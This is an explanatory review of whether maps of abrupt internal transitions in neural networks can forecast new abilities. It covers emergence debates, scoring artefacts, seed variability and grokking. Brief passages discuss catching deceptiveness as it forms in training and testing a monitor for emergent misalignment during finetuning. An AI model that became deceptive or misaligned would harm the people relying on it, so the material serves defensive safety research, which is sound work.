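# Can maps of sharp internal transitions help anticipate behavioural change in scaled models?

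## What a transition map is, and what it would have to predict

A transition map charts where a neural network's learned structure changes abruptly as training time, training data or model size varies. Physicists call such a chart a phase diagram, such as the one showing the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or vapour. Researchers have drawn transition maps for several kinds of small network. Some of them hope to use such maps to anticipate new abilities, including harmful ones, in much larger networks before anyone sees them in use.

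A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. To train a language model, developers show it text, have it assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and slightly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how far the predictions miss. Developers don't write grammar or arithmetic into the model, and CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they discover what a new model can do only after they have trained it.

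Most language models are transformers, which pass information through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which let the model use information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much it draws from each earlier token. Heads develop different functions during training, and much of the evidence on internal change concerns the moment when a head's function emerges.

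To study such moments, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved at different points in a training run. Pythia, a family of language models built for this kind of research, has 154 checkpoints per run, closely spaced over the first 512 steps and then saved every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Researchers also need repeated runs with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of a run, such as its initial parameters and the order of its data. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs to the family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and finds that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

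Developers routinely forecast a large model's loss by fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the losses of smaller models and extending it to the larger model's size and the amount of computation used to train it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that laboratories use these curves to plan training runs and to spot a run that is going wrong. Similar methods now work for some benchmark scores. Individual abilities improve less regularly. CSET gives the example of three-digit addition, which language models did badly until they reached a certain scale, when their scores jumped. Researchers use the term "emergence" for the appearance of an ability that smaller models lacked, and they disagree about how many of the reported jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring.

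### Internal and behavioural transitions

An internal transition is a change in what the network has learned to compute that happens within a short range of training time, data or model size. An example is when a group of attention heads starts to perform a new function. A behavioural transition is a comparably abrupt change in the model's outputs, from failing at a task to succeeding at it.

Sharp internal transitions sometimes coincide with changes in behaviour. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia checkpoints on a task that requires repeating a string from earlier in the prompt. The probability of the correct token stayed very small, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Between the same two checkpoints, several attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly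 to focusing on the relevant tokens. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so we can't tell from this comparison which change came first.

In grokking, a network generalises to unseen cases long after it has fitted its training examples. Its behaviour changes suddenly, although its internals change gradually. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues explain that the network slowly builds up a general method while it still answers from memory. Accuracy on new cases rises sharply only once the general method dominates and the memorised answers have gone. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, show a similar pattern as they grow, passing from producing new samples to reproducing their training data. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found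 that the learned variance, an internal quantity that seemed a natural sign of memorising, decreased linearly with model size, even where the model was still generalising, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the boundary.

Conversely, a network can change internally while its score stays the same. For example, it can replace a stored list of answers with a general rule that produces the same outputs on the test questions. Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, reports that small language models pass through stages during training, and that the boundaries between these stages are visible in the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a solution's effective complexity, even where they are not visible in the loss.

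These mismatches make early warning conceivable. If the structure forms first, someone examining the internals could learn of an ability before it appears in behaviour. But the mismatches also mean that researchers can infer little about behaviour from an internal transition until they have linked that particular structure to that particular ability.

### The case for watching transitions

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed organising the study of neural networks around transitions. Developmental interpretability is the attempt to understand a finished network through the steps in which it formed, much as a biologist studies an animal through its embryo. They argued that transitions clearly exist, that they are easy to find because certain measurable quantities change sharply when they occur, and that the same transitions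 may recur across networks.

For safety, a detector was meant to let evaluators identify when in training something had changed, and in which parameters, so that they could aim slower and more demanding analysis there. Ideally, developers would prevent a dangerous ability such as deceptiveness from forming, or abort the run when they detected the transition.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought this undersold the idea and made a stronger case in a comment under the post. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so outside observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to respond. At a transition the change is sudden and extrapolation fails, so transitions are what safety work most needs to detect.

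Hoogland and colleagues made the weaker claim that enough of a network's knowledge and computation, though not necessarily all of it, emerges in transitions to make them a useful organising principle. They made testing this an immediate priority. Proponents of the agenda also granted that some dangerous abilities may arrive in other ways, but they wanted to start with those that emerge in transitions because these are the hardest to anticipate. Among the ways the programme could fail, Hoogland and colleagues listed transitions being too rare, with almost everything apart from a few large structures accumulating gradually, and transitions being almost constant, with no way to sort the important from the trivial. A map would be nearly blank in the first case and too crowded to read in the second.

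The early results complicated Wentworth's argument. After four months of work, Timaeus, whose team included some of the people who wrote the agenda, reported "hidden" transitions in a language model with 3 million parameters and in a much smaller transformer that solved regression problems. These transitions did not necessarily take few training steps, and the group began to call them developmental stages instead. A slow change can still be extrapolated if somebody is measuring the right quantity, but extrapolation fails if nobody measures that quantity or if behaviour stays flat while the mechanism behind it grows.

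It was unclear from the start whether internal measurements would give enough notice. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the agenda, described training and test performance as lagging indicators of a transition. In his team's limited experience, an internal measure revealed a transition under way sooner, but he did not know whether it would do so early enough to catch a structure as it began to form. Three years later, Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, because researchers take apart a finished mechanism, work out what to measure, and then go back through the old checkpoints. They also describe developmental interpretability as a programme that aims more to explain than to predict. Several Timaeus researchers have since helped to found a larger organisation, Resolution, which says that their theory might show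 when to intervene in training, though not what behaviour to aim for.

### Reading a map

The training-time axis of a map shows when the change will come in a given run. The data axis, which might be the number of examples or the variety of tasks, shows what data the change needs to occur at all, and the model-size axis shows how large a network has to be for it to occur.

*Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) sketches a map of training steps against number of samples, for a model of fixed size that learns to generate data resembling its training samples. Early in training, the outputs are mostly noise. Later, the model produces new samples with the right statistics, and if it is large enough and training continues, it eventually memorises individual samples. More training data postpones memorisation, and changing the model size shifts the boundary. This qualitative map shows the order of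 the regions and which way a boundary moves, but gives no step counts that a developer could use.

A hypothetical example shows the uses and limits of such a chart. Suppose a team trains twelve networks on number puzzles: three sizes (1, 10 and 100 million parameters), each with four training sets (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 different puzzles), all for 50,000 steps. The team then examines each network's internals to see whether it stores the answers or has learned a general method. The smallest network switches from storing answers to using the general method somewhere between 10 and 100 puzzles, the middle one between 100 and 1,000, and the largest between 1,000 and 10,000. With the number of puzzles on the horizontal axis and network size on the vertical axis, the boundary slopes up to the right, because a bigger network has room for more stored answers.

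The team can use this chart to predict that a network with 10 million parameters and 5,000 puzzles will probably learn the general method, and that enlarging a network without enlarging its training set may make it go back to storing answers. For a network with a billion parameters, the trend suggests a boundary beyond 10,000 puzzles, but no run in the chart comes near that size, and the trend may not continue that far. The chart doesn't show when the general method appears, because the team looked only at the end of training. It also records mechanisms rather than behaviour, and a network that stores answers will still score perfectly on every puzzle it has already seen.

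With only one run at each point, the team cannot tell a boundary from chance variation between runs. In Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task, all ten seeds succeeded at 160 and at 410 million parameters, but some seeds never learned the task at smaller sizes. The successful runs learned it at widely different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Close to a boundary, then, a map can give a probability at best, and only if it is based on many runs.

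Training length can also move the boundary. In Timaeus's experiments with transformers that infer a regression problem from examples in the prompt, networks with few training tasks memorised and networks with many generalised. Networks with intermediate numbers generalised first and memorised later, so a map drawn halfway through those runs would differ from one drawn at the end. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that, in runs of 100,000 steps, networks above a threshold of task diversity kept moving towards the memorising solution as well as the general one, and in some settings approached the memorising solution faster. This disputes an earlier claim that above the threshold a transformer only gets closer to the general solution, however long it trains. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), however, proposes a lasting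 boundary, a critical diversity above which a network never comes to memorise. Its models could memorise only part of their training tasks once there were more than about 256, and a straight-line extrapolation suggests that they would memorise none near 5,000. Nobody has yet trained networks for long enough to test this hypothesis, so for now a map should state the training length at which a data boundary was measured.

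### What makes a forecast

A map describes runs that have finished. A statement drawn from it counts as a forecast only if other people can score it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) sets out rules for this scoring and compares unscored warning signals to weather lore.

A forecast can be scored only if the forecaster has defined the event beforehand. Howe counts an ability as present when a run first reaches a fixed, absolute level of performance. He had previously set the threshold at half of each run's best score, but a single late outlier was enough to break that definition. It also couldn't have been used during a run, because the best score isn't known until the run is over.

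Lead time is the step of the event minus the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 8,000 for an event at step 10,000 has a lead of 2,000 steps. A signal can track an event closely and still have no lead. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The alarm went off when the monitor's estimate of misalignment crossed 6%, and the event was measured misalignment crossing 6%. Among the 24 runs with both crossings, the alarm came before the event in 4, at the same step in 16 and after it in 4, for a median lead of zero. Howe calls this kind of signal a "nowcast". A rule that only detects each event as it happens can still rank runs perfectly from earliest to latest, so he always reports lead time alongside ranking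 skill.

Lead time alone is easy to inflate, since an alarm that sounds at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead. The false-alarm rate guards against this by measuring the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm still sounds. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) describes the trade-off for a signal of grokking, where a lower threshold brings earlier alarms but more false ones, and a higher threshold misses some events or catches them late. Its test set had 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not, so a different result in a single run would change the hit rate by 20 percentage points or the false-alarm rate by about 8.

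Howe caps the false-alarm rate at 5% and requires at least five negative runs, in which the ability never arrives, in every portion of the data. With only five, a single false alarm would exceed the cap. The choice of negative runs also matters, because some would have gained the ability with more training, which arguably makes an alarm correct, while others have settled into a structure that blocks it. Howe also creates negative runs, for example by removing from the training data all the repetition that would make copying useful. He notes that developers of the largest models have one run of each kind and no version in which the ability was blocked to compare it with.

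A forecaster should also give a range of training steps for the event, with evidence that the range is calibrated. Howe sets the width of the range from the errors on one group of runs, then counts how often the event falls inside it in held-out runs. A 90% interval should contain about nine events in ten. The range also has to be narrow enough to act on, because one that spans half of training would contain nearly every event without being useful.

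The next step is to test the rule on a configuration that wasn't used to build it. Howe freezes every constant, publishes the rule, and only then trains new networks with a different width, artificial language or learning rate, which he scores once. Biderman and colleagues set a higher standard, asking for a forecast from the training setup before the run finishes and, ideally, before it begins. Anyone using small networks to anticipate a large one must pass this kind of test, because the larger size is itself a new configuration, and the data and training recipe have usually changed too.

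## Benchmark scores across model sizes: real jumps or effects of scoring

The claim that abilities appear suddenly as language models grow rests mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of cases from earlier work in which scores stay near chance until the models reach some critical scale, then climb well above chance. It defined emergent abilities as those that only the larger models have, and concluded that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted them.

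The jump in three-digit addition is one of these cases. On a test that also covered subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations in training). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters (about 10²³ operations). Another case was Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters (about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations) without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

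The critical scale also depends on how developers build and train the model. On 14 tasks, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and LaMDA (137 billion) scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that higher-quality training data and differences in design may explain this. A boundary on the size axis of a transition map may therefore hold only for models built and trained in the same way.

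They also noticed that scoring might cause some of the jumps. A rule that gives a point only for a perfect answer can hide steady improvement. On six tasks, small models assigned more probability to the correct answers as they grew, while their scores stayed near chance. They doubted that this explained all the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a category.

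### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked out what such scoring does to a smoothly improving model. They start from a scaling law in which the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The probability of getting one token right is therefore

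p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the model earns a point only if every token is right. If an error on one token doesn't affect the chance of an error on the next, the expected score is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy ≈ p^L.

A scorer who counted the wrong tokens would instead find about L(1 − p) of them per answer, a number that falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens, the two ways of scoring compare as follows:

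| Chance that each token is right (p) | Share of answers that match exactly (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the model's errors per answer fall from five to two, but its exact-match score rises only slightly. From 0.80 to 0.95, errors fall by only another one and a half, yet the score rises by almost half of the full scale.

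A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At p = 0.50 the model gets about one answer in a thousand entirely right, so it has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which would make it seem unable to do the task at all. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede that the tokens of an answer are not independent, so the formula approximates the shape of the curve better than its exact height.

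"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Counting wrong tokens in the same answers, instead of exact matches, turned the jump into a steady improvement. Exact matching on a larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as the formula predicts.

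Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo next tested BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of a jump. In Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point when the right option receives the highest probability. This share is weaker evidence than it looks, because most tasks use these two metrics, which would therefore account for most of the jumps anyway. More direct evidence comes from tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped. The jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth.

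Finally, they deliberately created jumps in vision networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to classify several in a row correctly to score a point.

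The vision experiments show that a metric alone can produce a jump, but they can't show that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge this and claim only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages.

### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. To look for jumps, they plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against each model's pretraining loss, which is its average loss on that text, rather than against its size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model with long training did as well as a larger model that had reached the same loss sooner. If this holds in general,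 a map of these scores could replace its training-time and model-size axes with a single loss axis, as long as the training data stays the same.

Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold stayed the same.

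The paper's Brier score results bear directly on the mirage argument, because they show that a smooth curve on a continuous metric does not prove that an ability was growing all along. The Brier score improved before models reached the threshold loss, but no model above that loss did better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can approach 0.75 merely by spreading its probabilities more evenly, without knowing any of the answers.

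Du and colleagues found a threshold where improvement begins, but their result does not show that abilities generally appear suddenly. It covers continuous metrics on only two examinations, and scores climb gradually past the threshold, so the change from failure to success need not be abrupt.

The threshold has some use for forecasting. With the amount of training data fixed, loss follows a scaling law in model size, so a developer who knows the threshold can calculate how large a model must be to cross it. But someone must first have trained a model that crossed it, so the method gives no threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown. Du and colleagues add that larger scales may not bring any new abilities. The 2.2 figure also applies only to one corpus and one tokenizer.

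In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) broke down the flat part of the curve by question difficulty. They evaluated 56 public models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how badly the models below the threshold had done on each. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions first got worse and then improved. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out early on, so the overall score hardly moved. It began to rise sharply at about the scale where performance on the easy questions started to improve for the second time.

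One question shows how a larger model can do worse than a smaller one. The model has to complete a sentence about where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of 18% and gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will choose the wrong answer more confidently than one that guesses. Wu and Lo found opposing trends on six multiple-choice tasks, more clearly on some than on others.

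Wu and Lo turned the finding into a forecasting method. Using only the models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise in accuracy, while the usual S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. But Wu and Lo located the threshold by hand, by looking at where accuracy rose sharply, and chose the type of curve for each group of questions to match shapes they had already observed. A forecaster working in advance would know neither the threshold nor the shapes, so the result is retrospective, though others could now test the method on a new task.

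### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Rescoring with the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps, but a score that changes smoothly with scale may still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied models and checkpoints from five families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For individual questions, they measured how closely the result of each scoring step tracked the amount of training computation.

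The calculation begins with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On a benchmark of school science questions, this log probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. The next step keeps only the probabilities of the answer options and rescales them to add up to 1. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result into a Brier score made little difference, but converting it into accuracy weakened the correlation again.

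Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster who knew only the 0.4 could not tell which would happen. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability of the wrong options could differ by many orders of magnitude among models that gave the correct option the same probability.

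These fluctuations don't average out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options matters only where one of them is nearly as probable as the right answer. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues saw some sign that such trends exist, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but left open whether anyone can extend them reliably to larger models.

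### One model size, two kinds of outcome

Nearly all the curves so far are based on one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied what happens when models of the same size are trained hundreds of times with different random seeds.

Their main task was addition. They trained small transformers on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, which requires a procedure that works beyond the lengths seen in training. To make this learnable, they let the models write the answer backwards and marked the position of each digit. They varied the number of layers and, separately, the number of attention heads per layer, with 200 seeds at each size. A second task, counting from one number to another, used 250 seeds per size.

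At many sizes, most runs had either high or low accuracy on the longer sums, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, and so did their average accuracy. The most common result, however, jumped from failure to success at one size, because successful runs began to outnumber failed ones there.

Suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Averaged over many runs, success rises in a straight line. But a researcher with one run at each size has a 57% chance of seeing failures up to some size and successes at every larger size, which looks like a critical scale. Different researchers would see it at different sizes. Most of the other possible results go up and down. A single series can also look smooth if all its runs happen to come from the same gradually improving group. On the counting task, Zhao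 and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line, with the same data and training settings. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because the starting parameters it gives a small network have no meaningful relation to those it gives a larger one.

Exact matching could have caused the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous metric, and the runs still formed two groups. The metric was the highest token loss in each answer, averaged over answers. Averaging over all tokens would have hidden failures, because a single wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

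The experiments also show a real, abrupt change. Hardly any runs with one or two layers learned to add longer numbers, but highly successful runs appeared at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this point as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs succeeded only at a much larger size, so a researcher who trained one network per size would probably have placed the boundary too high.

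To test whether larger language models behave in the same way, the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models to random parameters. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% accuracy or higher, where 25% is the level of guessing among four options. Above 20%, all the runs scored roughly at the guessing level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently did so at 10%. The smaller model's split at 10% also appeared in its loss on MMLU, and a statistical test for more than one peak was significant (p < 0.001).

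These models had mostly learned to answer in the required form, and had recovered some of what they knew before. Their runs also shared everything below the replaced layers, so they only approximate a set of independent training runs. The largest models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, and nobody knows how often their abilities would split this way. There is separate evidence that whole runs of small language models can split. Baherwani and colleagues traced the differences between seeds in their repetition task to attention patterns.

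Zhao and colleagues' results count against both sides of the dispute. The groups stayed separate under a continuous metric, which suggests that scoring is not the only cause of jumps. Runs of the same size also gave different results, which is evidence against a fixed critical scale for each ability. A change in the probability of success can also explain an unexpected drop in the average. On the counting task, this probability first fell and then rose as the networks became wider, and average accuracy followed it, although the successful runs improved throughout.

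### How often scores follow a trend

Developers now usually predict benchmark scores in two steps. They forecast the larger model's pretraining loss with a scaling law, then convert that loss into a score using a curve fitted to smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often the second step works by revisiting 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved along a smooth, predictable curve on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it either got worse with scale, went up and down, was too noisy to read, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. A jump is therefore only one of several ways such a forecast can fail.

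Small differences in method changed the results. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another study, which used several of the same training datasets. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with scale in the study that offered fewer answer choices but followed a clean curve in the other. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in one study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one benchmark, two training datasets looked equally good when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but one looked much better when they measured it on computer code. Their evidence comes from two research projects, and they acknowledge that better techniques may make forecasts of benchmark scores more reliable.

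According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in benchmark scores across model sizes but do not remove it. The paper also describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data have matching capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they divide text into tokens. This strengthens the case for plotting scores against loss.

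This agrees with Du and colleagues but is harder to reconcile with the split among the Qwen runs. The training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth peak, while their MMLU losses formed separate clusters. Overall loss may predict the typical run well but fail to separate successes from failures near a boundary, where a forecast would be most useful.

### What scores can contribute to a map

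A developer could use the p^L formula to forecast a larger model's score, but would have to extend the smooth trend in p to that model and publish the prediction before training it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo instead rescored answers from existing models. Their smooth curves show that a better metric would have made the rise less surprising, but they found that metric after the rise had been observed, so the curves did not forecast it.

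Even a forecast made in advance would be sensitive to small errors in the per-token accuracy, p. Suppose the developer predicts p = 0.95 for ten-token answers, with an error of 0.02 in either direction. The predicted share of exact matches then ranges from 48% to 74%. A small error in p matters even more for longer answers.

A jump can matter even when a smoother metric shows gradual improvement. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit sum has no use for nine correct digits, and a computer program with one wrong token may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgement may have thresholds. If a harmful task works only when every step is right, all-or-nothing scoring is the appropriate measure of the danger, and the smoother metric is useful for anticipating it.

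A jump in a score is poor evidence for adding an internal transition to a map. In the p^L example, p rises smoothly, and the score can rise sharply without any reorganisation inside the network. The two groups in Zhao and colleagues' experiments are better evidence, because they persist under a continuous metric and occur among networks of the same size and training. They suggest that successful and failed runs have learned different procedures, but scores alone aren't enough to identify those procedures or determine when they formed.

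*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers test any claim of emergence by changing the metric, looking at easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompt and looking for a mechanism. They can do the first three using only a model's outputs. To look for a mechanism they have to examine the model's internals, because a jump that passes the first three checks could still come from many small improvements rather than one new mechanism.

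## Grokking: delayed generalisation in small networks

Grokking is one of the few jumps in accuracy whose internal mechanism researchers have worked out in detail. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described it in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. In arithmetic modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 = 3. The team wrote out every possible equation for an operation, trained a network on a random share of them and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or size, so it had to infer from the equations how the numbers relate.

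In the best-known run, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the equations. It got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed little improvement until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. To show how late generalisation can come, Power and colleagues had turned off weight decay for this run, a technique that shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every step. In another experiment, weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most of the other techniques they tried.

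The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, when networks were trained on about 25–30% of the equations, removing 1% of the data made them take 40–50% longer to generalise. The time they took to fit the training equations hardly changed. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose together. On one complicated operation, networks never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the equations. Halfway through such a run, test accuracy alone can't distinguish a network that will generalise later from one that never will.

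### The mechanism behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They had trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Its method turns addition into rotation around a circle:

1. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network stores the point as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
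2. The middle of the network combines the two points into the angle of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the results.

The network needs several frequencies because one alone barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network in the main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

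To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing nearly everything else lowered it by 70%. They built two progress measures from these tests and applied them to earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from the output, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

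| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training set) | Change inside the network | Performance on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network stores the training answers and does not use the five frequencies | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The rotation method grows gradually; restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes the stored answers | Jumps to nearly perfect |

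The internal change was therefore gradual, and most of it came before the jump. Restricted loss began to fall during circuit formation, thousands of epochs before performance on new sums improved. It could not have given warning during training, however, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies used to compute it, and a run with another random seed may settle on different ones. They also tracked how strongly the weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, which does not require knowing the frequencies in advance. That measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when test performance was already changing. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no criterion for predicting when the jump would come.

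### Two solutions in competition

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network stops using memorised answers that already fit its training data perfectly. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger parameters. Weight decay, however, shrinks the parameters, so training favours the solution that produces confident answers with smaller parameters. Varma and colleagues call this solution more efficient.

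Each additional training example makes memorising less efficient, because the network has one more answer to store. A general method already covers the new example, so its efficiency stays the same. At some critical dataset size the two solutions are equally efficient. The network settles on memorising if the dataset is smaller than this, and on the general method if it is larger. It learns the general method more slowly, which delays generalisation.

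Varma and colleagues first tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed tables, one of memorised answers and one of general answers, where training could change only the strength of each. Grokking appeared when the general table was more efficient and slower to learn. Test loss fell immediately when both tables were equally quick to learn, and never fell when the general table was less efficient. The team then measured efficiency in real transformers and found that networks that had to memorise random answers needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the general method did not.

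Varma and colleagues also used the theory to predict an effect, which they called ungrokking, that as far as they knew nobody had reported. If a network that has already grokked then trains on a dataset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, so the network should lose its ability to generalise. They trained networks on all the sums, continued training on subsets of different sizes, and measured accuracy on the sums they had left out. Accuracy dropped from high to near zero within a narrow range of subset sizes. The drop occurred at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory implied, and it also occurred on other tasks.

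Near the critical dataset size, a network might settle on a mixture of both solutions and reach only middling test accuracy, an outcome called semi-grokking. The theory allowed this but did not require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The critical size varied between random seeds, so a boundary on the data axis of a transition map is a band rather than a line.

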